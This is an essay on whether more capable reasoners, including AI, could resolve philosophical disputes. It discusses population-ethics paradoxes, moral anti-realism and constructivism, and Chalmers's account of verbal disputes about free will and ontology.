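| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 people at 100, and another 100 at 50 | 15,000 | 75 |
| B | 200 people at 80 | 16,000 | 80 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, plus 100 people in some distant place whose lives are less good but well worth living. B has as many people as A+, and they are all equally well off. Each of these claims about the three populations has something going for it:

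1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people with lives worth living and harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it equally.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.
4. B is not better than A, because having more people does not make up for their all having worse lives.

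The first three claims imply that B is better than A, and the fourth denies it. They cannot all be true.

The fourth claim matters more when the same steps are repeated, though a reader may not care much about it at 80, which is still a very good life. The next round adds 200 people at 40 to population B, then levels everyone to 64. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about 105 million people with a welfare of just over 1, and the reasoning behind the first three claims implies that this is better than 100 people with excellent lives. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

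The proof does not show which claim to drop. People who rank populations by total welfare keep the first three and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. People who rank them by average welfare reject claim 1, since the average falls from 100 to 75. But their view implies that in a world where everyone is in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement, because it would raise the average. Someone who thinks the very best lives have a special value can reject claim 2. A few philosophers reject claim 3. Others say that A and A+ cannot be compared, so A+ is neither worse than A nor at least as good, which also blocks the inference to the Repugnant Conclusion.

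A more capable reasoner could not successfully defend all four claims together, because they form a contradiction. It also could not determine from the proof alone which claim to reject. Chalmers sees this pattern across philosophy. He observes that an argument for a substantial conclusion nearly always has some premise that opponents can deny without giving up much, so arguments tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement rather than agreement.

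Mathematicians, like philosophers, could reject a conclusion by denying a premise, but they would have to give up far more. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the proof depends on only three axioms, the standard ones that Lean users rely on for ordinary mathematics. Anyone who rejected the theorem by denying one of these axioms would have to abandon or rework a great deal of other mathematics.

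When the axioms don't settle a question, mathematicians are in much the same position as philosophers. The continuum hypothesis, the subject of Hilbert's first problem, states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither refute nor prove it. Mathematicians who want a yes or a no must argue about which further axioms to believe, and a proof checker cannot settle that argument.

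### Searching for impossibility proofs

Even so, a proof that moral principles conflict is one of the few things in moral philosophy that everyone can check. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any theory of population ethics must accept at least one counterintuitive conclusion. Few such theorems need difficult mathematics. The hard part is finding principles that people believe and that turn out to conflict.

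This has led to the proposal that AI systems should search for more of them. A system would start with principles that philosophers are reluctant to give up, write them in a formal language and look for combinations that conflict. Twenty principles give about a million combinations, too many for a person to work through. A checker could confirm any conflict the system found. If the system found none, it could try to show that the principles are compatible by describing a case in which they all hold.

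In one informal trial, Claude produced three impossibility proofs. One was mildly interesting, another depended almost entirely on how it defined a term, and the third was a special case of a theorem Amartya Sen published in 1970. Models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should have no difficulty with the mathematics, but a proof checker accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem is pointless. OpenAI avoided much of this problem in October by giving its model open problems that mathematicians already cared about. Philosophers could do the same by listing principles they want tested for compatibility.

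Weinberg thinks a good deal of philosophy has this conditional form. He expects some future AI to work out whether a principle is compatible with a judgment, whether an argument is valid, and which theory of one thing fits best with a given theory of another. He adds that most solutions philosophers offer depend on assumptions, stated or unstated.

That seems right, and it would be a large achievement. A complete map of the conflicts would show everything a person must accept or reject to hold each position on population ethics. Almost everyone would probably abandon some positions after seeing what they require, which is how philosophers came to agree that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. I doubt that the map would rule out all but one position. When two positions have different implausible implications, a person still has to judge which are harder to believe, and reasoners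 with different priors may judge differently.

### Questions that leave philosophy

Philosophy has a poor record partly because questions leave the subject once people can answer them, as Bertrand Russell argued in the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*. Astronomy, for example, used to belong to philosophy, and Newton called his great work *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. Philosophy would therefore always be full of unanswered questions, even if its methods were good.

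So the record is biased, and the failure to settle today's philosophical questions is not a fair measure of how well people answer philosophical questions in general, though it may show how hard the remaining ones are. Suppose philosophers began with 100 questions, and in each century people found methods for answering a third of the remaining ones. After four centuries about 20 would be left, and each would have a one-in-three chance of getting a method in the next century.

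Suppose instead that 50 of the questions could never be answered, and that people found methods for half of the others each century. After four centuries, 53 questions would be left, only three of them answerable, and the chance of finding a method for any given one in the next century would be about 3%. In both histories, philosophy would be left only with questions that nobody had found a way to answer.

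The second is probably closer to the truth, since questions clearly differ in difficulty and free will has been on the list since antiquity. But these numbers describe human inquirers, and a more capable reasoner might find methods for answering questions that people never could. Russell allowed for this when he wrote that some of the deepest questions, such as whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to human beings, would stay insoluble unless the powers of the human intellect became "of quite a different order".

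### Inventing a way to check

People have sometimes made a vague question checkable without doing any experiment. Before the 1930s, nobody had an exact account of what it means to calculate something by following rules. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed one. Their definitions looked very different but picked out exactly the same calculations, as did other definitions people tried. This agreement was good evidence that they had captured the idea everyone had in mind. Mathematicians could then prove that certain problems have no general method of solution.

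A more capable reasoner might work out several exact definitions of freedom from different starting points and see whether they coincide. The early signs are not encouraging, because two natural definitions don't coincide if determinism is true. People could still act on their own reasons, but they could not do otherwise given exactly the same past. Philosophers already disagree about which of these freedom requires. There could be a deeper definition that nobody has thought of, as there was for calculation.

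Another approach is to answer part of the question scientifically. If neuroscientists showed that earlier events fully determine every human choice, libertarians about free will would have to give up their position. Compatibilists and those who deny free will could accept the finding without changing their minds, so most of the dispute would remain.

Any new method would also need to be tested before people had reason to trust it. People could test an early telescope by looking at a distant ship and checking what they had seen when the ship came into port, before they trusted what the telescope showed of the Moon. A reasoner could likewise try a new philosophical method first on questions whose answers are already known. Philosophy has a few of these, mostly small ones, but success on them might not carry over to questions like free will.

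Finding a good method would help decide between this diagnosis and McGinn's. If the obstacle is missing feedback, ordinary philosophers who learned the method should begin to agree, just as ordinary mathematicians could work on calculation once they had Turing's definition. If the obstacle is the human mind, the method might work only for the reasoner that invented it.

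## The view that some disputes have no fact to settle

Better ways of checking philosophical answers would help only if the disputes had correct answers. Anti-realists about a subject think it has no facts independent of the attitudes or practices of the people who argue about it. Ethics is the main example, though most philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured moral realism.

Suppose two reasoners, Ada and Ben, know every fact outside ethics and never make a logical error. In Parfit's puzzle, population B has more people than population A but a lower level of welfare. Ada thinks B is better than A, and Ben thinks it is worse. Both have studied the proof showing what each must give up, and neither has changed their mind. Most realists would say that at least one of them is wrong. Anti-realists explain the disagreement in several different ways.

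### Error theory, expressivism and constructivism

Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie, think that Ada and Ben are both wrong. They hold that people who call one outcome better than another mean that it is better whatever anyone thinks, and that nothing has that feature. *If Nothing Matters* (Kahane 2017) presents this view as agreeing with realists about moral language and with anti-realists about the world. Two learned witch-hunters could disagree in the same way about which villager is a witch, even though there are no witches. If error theory is true, reasoners as good as Ada and Ben should have noticed, and both would drop the claim that either population is objectively better. They might still want different populations to exist, but they would have resolved the question in the strict sense by correctly showing that it has no answer.

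Expressivists think that Ada and Ben's moral judgments express attitudes or plans rather than describe anything. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Allan Gibbard's slogan, "Thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do". On this view, Ada and Ben disagree rather as a couple do when one wants to spend the summer by the sea and the other in the mountains, and more information may not help. Expressivists don't usually conclude that both are right, though. Ada can still call Ben mistaken, because saying so expresses her opposition to his plan. But the disagreement may last, since no independent fact can decide between them.

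Constructivists believe there are moral truths but think they depend on the standpoint of the people judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they deny that any normative facts determine what we ought to do independently of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to the same basic moral duties. On her view, if two reasoners disagree about those duties, at least one has reasoned badly.

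Sharon Street, who follows Hume, thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, which is roughly that you have a reason to do something if the judgment that you have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons. Ada and Ben could then both be right, each relative to their own values. Philosophers dispute whether constructivism in general is a kind of anti-realism, but Street classifies her own version as anti-realist.

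### An argument for lasting disagreement

Street's view leads to an argument that better reasoning may never bring people together:

1. What is morally true for a reasoner depends on the attitudes she starts with.
2. Two reasoners can start with different attitudes without either having made a mistake.
3. Learning more facts and removing contradictions need not make their attitudes the same.
4. So two reasoners may end up with different moral views, however well they reason, and both may be right.

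Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that disagreement could last. Premise 1 is needed only to show that both sides could be right. A realist might accept premises 2 and 3 but say that one of the reasoners was unlucky, because she began from a mistaken starting point that she can't correct by reasoning. On this view the dispute still has an answer, and somebody else might have it.

Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Many philosophers have argued that moral realism is false if such disagreements exist. The argument works only if anyone who reasons well enough could reach the moral truth. Realists may well hope so, but McGinn thinks that good human reasoning could never reach some facts about consciousness, and someone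 could say the same about ethics.

Street's best-known example is an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to a 1999 article by Gibbard. This Caligula values torturing people for fun above everything else. He knows exactly what his victims feel, and none of his values conflict. Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture them. Everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, but no argument from premises he accepts could show him that he ought to stop.

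Her view still allows people to be wrong about their own reasons. If you judge that you must get to Rome immediately, and can only do so by flying, you have a reason to fly even if you have never heard of aeroplanes. If you want a bowl of chili that contains nuts, and you are allergic to nuts, your deeper commitment to staying alive gives you a stronger reason not to eat it. A real tyrant probably makes many mistakes like these. He may want loyal friends, for example, and fail to see that his cruelty drives them away. A more capable reasoner could point out such mistakes, which might end many real moral disputes, and the Caligula example shows only that some could remain.

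Street's main argument for the first premise, published in 2006, starts from evolution. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children, for instance, tended to leave more descendants. If a realist says this process had nothing to do with independent moral truths, she has to accept that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to match them. If the realist says instead that evolution favoured people who could see those truths, she is offering a scientific explanation, and a simpler one is that caring for children helped people leave descendants whether or not it was truly good.

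Guardo points out that the first half of this dilemma shows at most that realism would leave us with little moral knowledge, and that conclusion could be true even if it is unwelcome. Realists can also deny that every starting point was equally likely to be correct. They may find it more credible from the outset that agony is bad than that it is good. Street says evolution gave us that judgment too. But it is hard to see how anyone could assess human moral judgment without relying on some of it, and Street has to rely on judgments about evidence that also have an evolutionary history.

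### Whether Caligula has made a mistake

Korsgaard would say that he has. In her view, a person who pursues any goal must value her own capacity to reason, because it is what makes her goals worth pursuing. Consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in other people, including anyone she might like to torture. Critics have objected that something can be necessary for value without being valuable itself. Nobody could hear a concert without air, for example, but that doesn't make air worth caring about for its own sake. Caligula could also value his own reason simply because it is his, which is selfish but not obviously inconsistent.

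James Lenman, who like Street draws on Hume, rules out torture for fun in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he appeals to what people can justify when they deliberate together, and he sees a case like Caligula's as a political collapse rather than a failure of reflection. On this view, other people can still criticize Caligula, but careful reflection alone would not change his mind.

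Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational agents would converge on what they want done in any given situation. For Smith, a fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires as coherent and unified as possible. He thinks that what anyone has reason to do is whatever fully rational agents would all want done in her situation. His evidence is that moral argument has already produced agreement on matters people once fought over, such as slavery, and that many remaining disagreements come from poor reflection. He accepts that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes.

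Smith and Street disagree about how far making people's desires more coherent would bring them into agreement. Coherence can show that one of a person's desires doesn't fit with the rest, but two people who start with different desires can both become coherent and still want different things. Smith therefore needs rationality itself to require certain desires, or to move every possible reasoner toward the same desires, whatever they start with. Past agreement about slavery is weak evidence for this, because the people who came to agree were all human and already had a lot in common.

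Derek Parfit hoped that people's moral beliefs would converge, but he did not define moral truth as whatever they would converge on. In *On What Matters* (2011), he suggested that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best forms of Kantian ethics, contractualism (which bases morality on principles that people could reasonably accept) and rule-based consequentialism support the same principles. He thought that if there were no objective truths about reasons, nothing would matter. Smith, Street and others responded in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016).

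Parfit's claim depends heavily on what counts as a "distorting influence". Wishful thinking and self-interest are fair examples, because we can recognise them without first knowing who is right about ethics. But if Caligula's love of cruelty counts as distorting merely because it leads him to the wrong answer, the claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Street can accept a good deal of convergence among human beings, since she thinks shared human nature gives people similar reasons. Her main disagreement with Parfit is about minds that start with different values.

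Parfit's own example of such a mind is a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational, even though the man doesn't contradict himself. Street replied in 2009 that the man looks much less irrational once we fill in the details. Perhaps he is calmly detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking on hot coals.

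*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Street has changed the example, because pain without distress isn't as bad. To keep the suffering equal, the paper imagines a machine that will cause the Tuesday-indifferent man intense suffering on Tuesday while convincing him that it is Wednesday. His alternative is moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

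This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the man seem sensible, but it doesn't show that he has made an error he would recognise. He knows exactly what he will feel and picks Tuesday anyway, so a realist must say that his indifference is itself a mistake, apart from any false belief or inconsistency.

### Two tests for facts

Bernard Williams proposed in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) asking what best explains convergence. Astronomers agree that Jupiter has moons, and the best explanation is that they have observed the moons. Williams thought that people might also converge in ethics, but that moral facts would not explain why they did.

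Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give several explanations of this kind in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Or they may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, or because countries conformed to keep the peace and make trade easier. The Mormon Church, for example, had long endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

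None of these explanations requires a moral fact. But they are incomplete, because people also argued about slavery, listened to those who had escaped it and changed their minds. A realist can say the arguments persuaded people because they were good, while an anti-realist can say they appealed to sympathies the audience already had. Williams's test doesn't settle which explanation is better, but it does suggest what evidence to look for. If humans, Martians and a reformed Caligula agreed without ever having met, trade and political pressure could hardly explain it. Even then, Korsgaard could explain their agreement by what it takes to be an agent, without appealing to independent facts.

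In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposes a test based on disagreement. A subject has "cognitive command" if we can know in advance that every disagreement in it involves some cognitive shortcoming, such as missing information, faulty reasoning or prejudice, except for disagreements that come from vagueness or from different views about how much evidence is enough. If two people count the eggs in a box and get different numbers, at least one has miscounted, but two people may disagree about whether a joke is funny without either having such a shortcoming.

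Ethics fails the test if Street's Caligula is possible. Realists can answer that anyone who fails to see that torture is wrong has a shortcoming, which is moral blindness. They may be right, but they need a way to identify the blindness other than by the disagreement itself. Otherwise any subject could pass, even humour, because its defenders could call anyone who disagreed with them blind to it.

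Failing the test doesn't prove that there are no facts, either. Two excellent mathematicians might disagree about the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute, without either having an identifiable shortcoming. Some mathematicians still think the hypothesis is true or false. If there were a fact that nobody could reach, people would disagree just as blamelessly as if there were no fact.

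### What a person would value after reflection

Many anti-realists hold that what is good, relative to a person, is what she would value with full information and time to reflect, not simply what she now prefers. On this view, she can be wrong about her values today, and a more capable reasoner seems to have something to discover.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to this view, doubts that it picks out a single set of values, because the values someone ends up with may depend on how they get there. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad logic turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether the ideal version of an altruist should read it, since she would call the change brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Reading order could matter too. Two copies of her might read the same enormous library from opposite ends and end up with different values.

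He considers three ways to choose the right route and finds a problem with each. Full information, though it sounds neutral, doesn't determine how to balance simple principles against strong intuitions when they conflict. The person could choose the procedure she now favours, but she may be torn between several, or wrong to favour the one she does. Deferring to the procedure her ideal self would choose is circular, because she needs a procedure to find out who that ideal self is. A brainwashed person could also wholeheartedly approve of the process that brainwashed her.

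Carlsmith allows that the routes may still lead to many of the same conclusions. For example, few of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. But where the conclusions differ, a single person can end up in the same position as Ada and Ben.

Sometimes a person's present attitudes don't give an answer either. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* imagines someone who judges both that she ought to choose soup over salad and that she ought to choose salad over soup. On Street's view, judgments in such direct conflict aren't genuine judgments, so they give her no reason to choose either dish. The paper treats this as an objection to constructivism, because the soup and the salad both seem worth choosing. The same result would be less surprising in population ethics. If someone finds all four of Parfit's conflicting claims compelling and has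 no deeper commitment that decides between them, her attitudes may not contain an answer.

### Convergence with and without moral facts

According to *Science-informed normativity* (2022), people closer to moral anti-realism expect moral progress to have many possible outcomes, while those closer to moral realism expect only a few, or perhaps one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar view about a future in which everyone has superintelligent advisers. They think most people are more likely to accept the correct moral view and act on it if realism is true, but that even then this is far from certain. The correct view might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act, people might avoid learning something so demanding. If they don't, people might learn it and carry on as before, as many of us do after hearing arguments for giving more to charity.

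They think convergence is unlikely if anti-realism is true, because moral views have too many "free parameters", settings that neither facts nor logic determine. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is and which of countless possible experiences contain the most of it, including experiences that no human has ever had. Present agreement is weak evidence that people would converge, because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different values all want more of them. Small differences in values that matter little now can lead people to want very different things as they pursue those values further.

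This argument is strong for the question it addresses, whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. It is weaker for most familiar moral disputes. Utilitarians who can't agree on the best possible experience can still agree that factory farming is wrong. People's starting points may be similar enough to settle many such questions, even if nothing beyond human attitudes makes the answers correct.

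Convergence among reasoners with very different origins would be evidence for realism, or at least for Korsgaard's kind of constructivism. Convergence among reasoners with similar values or training would be much weaker evidence. Persistent disagreement among very different reasoners would favour anti-realism somewhat, though a realist could still say that most of them had the wrong starting points.

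### Time, God and free will

Anti-realism is much less plausible for some other philosophical disputes. Bentham's Bulldog observes that our attitudes do not determine whether God exists or which theory of time is true. On the A-theory, there is an objective present and time really passes, while on the B-theory, events come earlier or later than one another but no moment is objectively present. If two flawless reasoners disagreed about whether God exists, one of them would be wrong, even if neither could ever find out. We would not say that God exists relative to one reasoner but not the other.

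In the free will debate, whether determinism is true doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, but whether a person deserves blame for a determined choice may depend on people's attitudes. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is bound up with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that a belief in determinism neither could nor should make us give them up. If there is nothing more to responsibility than this, two societies with different practices of blame might both be right. Many opponents of compatibilism would answer that resenting a wrongdoer involves assuming he had a certain kind of control, and that whether he had it is a matter of fact.

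### Settling the dispute about anti-realism

Even if there are no independent moral facts, it could be a fact that there are none. A more capable reasoner might therefore settle whether anti-realism is true without resolving Ada and Ben's disagreement. Many philosophers would consider settling anti-realism one of the most important results in the subject.

Street has made the even stronger claim that constructivism about reasons for action follows from every possible standpoint, because her argument from evolution should persuade anyone who works through it. Realists would then be wrong by their own standards. Guardo replies that this conflicts with her view that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, who usually follows the evidence but thinks she shouldn't draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Scepticism about morality would do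 that, so Street's argument fails for her. Guardo doesn't find this very worrying, because actual realists accept ordinary standards of evidence. It is more of a problem for a forecast about every possible reasoner, because if reasoners can differ in their standards of evidence without being mistaken, even flawless ones may not agree about anti-realism.

Moral anti-realism is also hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog notes that nobody can directly verify that moral truth depends only on what we would value under ideal conditions, so anyone who claims to know this is claiming the same kind of knowledge that seemed hard to get. The anti-realist still needs a philosophical argument, with premises that a realist can reject.

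If that argument succeeded, though, some moral questions might become easier. What a person would value after reflection is partly a psychological question, and Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to answer such questions more readily than it would find independent moral facts. A capable system could predict how Ada would respond to each argument, or simulate her reflection many times from slightly different starting points, and people could check some of its shorter-term predictions against what she later thought. The system would have found an answer for Ada if she favored the larger population in nearly every simulation, but if she favored the smaller one in half of them, it would have found that the question has no single answer even for her.

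## The view that many disputes are about words

A dispute can also last when both sides already know all the relevant facts. William James told a story about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk to keep it between them. Some people agreed about where the man and the squirrel were but argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "go round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he does go round it. He never gets from the squirrel's front to its side or back, so in another sense he doesn't.

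In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a key word means. It is only partly verbal if they also have a real disagreement about the subject. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing as well as on the sentence they argue over. Two people who agreed about the man's path could have a real disagreement over the same sentence if one of them thought the animal was a mouse. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the free will debate" is verbal, since it may be verbal between one compatibilist and one opponent but real between another pair.

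One side in a verbal dispute may be right about the word. If English speakers all use "go round" in the first sense, and both parties mean to follow common usage, whoever says the man goes round the squirrel is correct. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, because the loser learns only a fact about English.

### Banning the word

People often can't define the words they use, so asking each side for a definition is an unreliable way to find verbal disputes. Chalmers proposes a test that does not need definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

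1. Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to find a sentence, in the words that remain, on which they still disagree. This disagreement has to be part of the original one. If the parties came to agree about the new sentence, then, being reasonable, they would come to agree about the old one too.
3. If they find such a sentence, at least part of their dispute was about more than the word. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, ban that as well and repeat.
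4. If they can't find one, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the ban has left them without the words to say what they disagree about.

Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet will probably struggle to state their disagreement without the word "planet", since they agree about its size and orbit.

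### What is left of the free will dispute

Chalmers applies the test to a dispute about freedom. One philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (control), and another says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices (ultimate origin).

Suppose that determinism is true, and that Clara steals a bicycle because she wants it. The compatibilist says she acted freely, and the libertarian says that in a determined world she did not. If they stop using the word "free", both can agree that Clara had control, since she did what she wanted. They can also agree that she was not the ultimate origin of her choice, since the past and the laws of nature had fixed it before she was born. They no longer contradict each other, because each was right about a different ability.

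They may still disagree about whether Clara is morally responsible. The libertarian may think that responsibility requires ultimate origin, while the compatibilist thinks control is enough. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen might have disagreed in this way. Other pairs might agree about responsibility too. Both might think that Clara owes the owner an apology and a bicycle but does not deserve to suffer for what she did. They would then differ only over whether an act has to meet the higher standard to be called "free". Chalmers thinks this might be true of J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, whose published positions on free will look opposed.

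"Morally responsible" is unclear, so the two sides may need to ban it too. They could instead discuss the sentence "Clara ought to suffer for the theft, even if her suffering does nobody any good." If one side accepts that sentence and the other rejects it, they have a serious disagreement about punishment, and arguing about the word "free" was a poor way to pursue it. Other philosophers' underlying disagreement is about whether Clara could have done otherwise, so they would need to examine the word "could" next.

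The test does not settle some of the free will debate. Libertarians and people who deny free will can agree that being "free" means being the ultimate origin of one's actions, and still disagree about whether anyone is, so banning the word would not bring them closer to agreement.

Some philosophers would object that the two sides have left out the main question of whether control or ultimate origin is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that people can investigate how English speakers use the word, but once the two sides agree about what each ability is like and how much it matters, nothing else of importance depends on the label. But Sider (2009) argues in *Ontological Realism* that freedom is obviously compatible with determinism if "free" means "not in chains", and obviously incompatible with it if "free" means "undetermined". The word's ordinary meaning seems to keep the debate from becoming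 trivial. Still, Sider allows philosophers to abandon an ordinary word when something else can fix the topic, and responsibility can do that for many people who argue about free will.

### Whether tables exist

Philosophers have also suspected that some disputes about what exists are verbal. Peter van Inwagen holds that there are no tables, only particles "arranged tablewise". David Lewis thought that there are tables, and that any objects make up a further object. On his view, the Eiffel Tower and the coins in your pocket together make up a single thing. The two could agree about the position of every particle and still disagree about whether there are tables.

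Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, argues that disputes like this are merely verbal. He begins with an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked as she does, it would be much more sensible for a visitor to conclude that their word "cup" covers all drinking vessels than that they all make the same strange mistake about the objects in front of them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, on which we should, other things being equal, interpret people so that what they say comes out true or at least reasonable. For Hirsch, a dispute is verbal if each side ought to conclude that a community that talked like the other side would speak truly in its own language.

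Most disputes are not verbal by this standard. A friend of Hirsch thought that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. A community that agreed with him would be wrong, because its members would take the claim back after a few experiments, and a charitable interpretation has to account for what people would say after seeing more evidence. Hirsch also sees no plausible way to interpret both sides as speaking truly in disputes about whether God exists or whether there is life on other planets.

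The dispute about tables is different. People in a community that talked like van Inwagen would behave as usual at dinner and know as much physics as anyone else. Lewis could interpret their "there is" as leaving out most objects with parts. Van Inwagen could interpret "there is a table", as Lewis's community uses it, to mean that some particles are arranged tablewise. No experiment would make either community retract its claims. Hirsch concludes that the only remaining question is which of them speaks plain English, and that neither does. Ordinary speakers say that there are tables, which van Inwagen denies, and they don't recognise an object made of a tower and some coins, which Lewis accepts. On this view, common sense is right, but only about how English is used.

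Sider thinks the dispute is real. He points out that both sides mean the same thing by "table", since they agree about what something would have to be like to be a table. In a universe with only two particles, Lewis would count three things, because he thinks the two particles make up a third. Someone who thinks that particles never make up anything would count two. They can state this disagreement without mentioning tables, so if it is verbal, the ambiguous phrase has to be "there is". That phrase would need several meanings, none better than the others for describing the world.

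Sider thinks that one meaning of "there is" is better than the others because it fits the structure of the world, as the word "electron" does. The word "grue", which philosophers invented for things that are green before some future date or blue after it, does not fit that structure. People who sorted objects into grue and not grue could say many true things, but they would miss how the objects really resemble one another. If ordinary English uses a different meaning of "there is", philosophers can introduce a new language, which Sider calls Ontologese, and ask in it whether there are tables.

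His main argument is that every serious theory has to talk about what there is. We have reason to believe in the structure that our best theories rely on, so we have some reason to believe in the structure that "there is" describes. But physicists would make the same predictions whether they talked like Lewis or like van Inwagen. The success of physics shows that physicists need some meaning of "there is", but it is hard to see how it favours Lewis's meaning or van Inwagen's.

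Hirsch's account also has a weakness. Two people arguing about whether geese live by the bank stop once someone distinguishes riverbanks from the places that keep money, but Lewis and van Inwagen would keep arguing. Each would reject the other's translation and insist that he was talking about existence in the strictest sense. Sider admits that this doesn't refute Hirsch, since people can talk past one another without being able to tell. In a later reply, *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese* (2014), Sider says he isn't trying to convert Hirsch, but to show that anyone who believes the world has the right kind of structure can resist the argument. He calls that condition "a big if".

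### Resolution by dissolution

If a dispute is wholly verbal, neither side is wrong about the subject, so even a perfect reasoner could not find out which side is right about it. The reasoner could still resolve the dispute by showing that no further question remains. This might not take long, since it requires no experiment and no concept beyond human reach. The people involved can check the result themselves by trying to say what they still disagree about.

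Because a dispute can be verbal for one pair of philosophers and real for another, a capable reasoner would have many pairs to check. A system that had read everything on free will could sort compatibilists and their opponents by whether they disagree about punishment, about what people could have done, or only about a word. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers mentions cases in which several parties all know the truth and only their words stop them from seeing that they agree. The system might also find that some agreement is only verbal, since the 59% of philosophers who favour compatibilism may mean different things by it.

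Showing that a dispute is verbal is hard, because failing to find a real disagreement doesn't prove that there isn't one. A better reasoner would search more thoroughly, and would sometimes discover that two people who seemed to be arguing over a word had a real disagreement that neither had managed to state.

Hirsch's verdict on tables depends on a similar assumption. He supposes that philosophers have reached the stage at which, as Lewis put it, "all is said and done", and no new argument would change anyone's mind. Hirsch accepts that before this stage such disputes may not be verbal in his sense. A more capable reasoner might find a new argument. If van Inwagen would admit on hearing it that there are tables, then he has been mistaken, and charity no longer requires us to interpret him as speaking a different language.

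Correctly showing that a dispute is about words might not end it. Some people, probably including Lewis and van Inwagen, would reject the diagnosis. Others might accept it and then have a practical dispute over which meaning to adopt. Chalmers thinks this is the best way to understand astronomers' arguments about Pluto. Such disputes can matter a great deal, since whether people call an act "torture" affects what they are prepared to do about it. One person may want "free will" to mean control over one's actions, because the phrase helps us judge how people behave. Another may want to reserve it for being the ultimate origin of one's actions, so that nobody can use it to justify retribution. A more capable reasoner could predict the effects of each usage, but people who want different things from the term might still choose differently.

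### Where the words run out

The test has one important exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would stop its speakers from stating their moral disagreements but would not resolve any of them. Chalmers thinks something similar happens in English with a few basic concepts.

Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist disagree about whether it is right to tell a lie that would save someone's life. If they ban the word "right", they can still disagree about whether the person ought to lie. If they also ban "ought", "should", "wrong" and all related words, they can no longer state their disagreement, because they agree about what the lie is and whom it would save. Yet it would be odd to conclude that they had agreed all along. Chalmers calls a concept like "ought" a bedrock concept, one so basic that no simpler terms would make the disagreement clearer. The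 dispute about Clara had already reached this concept when the two sides asked whether she ought to suffer.

Consciousness seems to be another. Two people might agree about everything that happens in a mouse's brain and everything a mouse can do, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they give up that word, they can ask whether the mouse has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these are much the same question. If they give up those phrases too, they have no way left to state their disagreement. Chalmers believes they still have a real one. Daniel Dennett thought that once people have settled what a creature can detect, report and do, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

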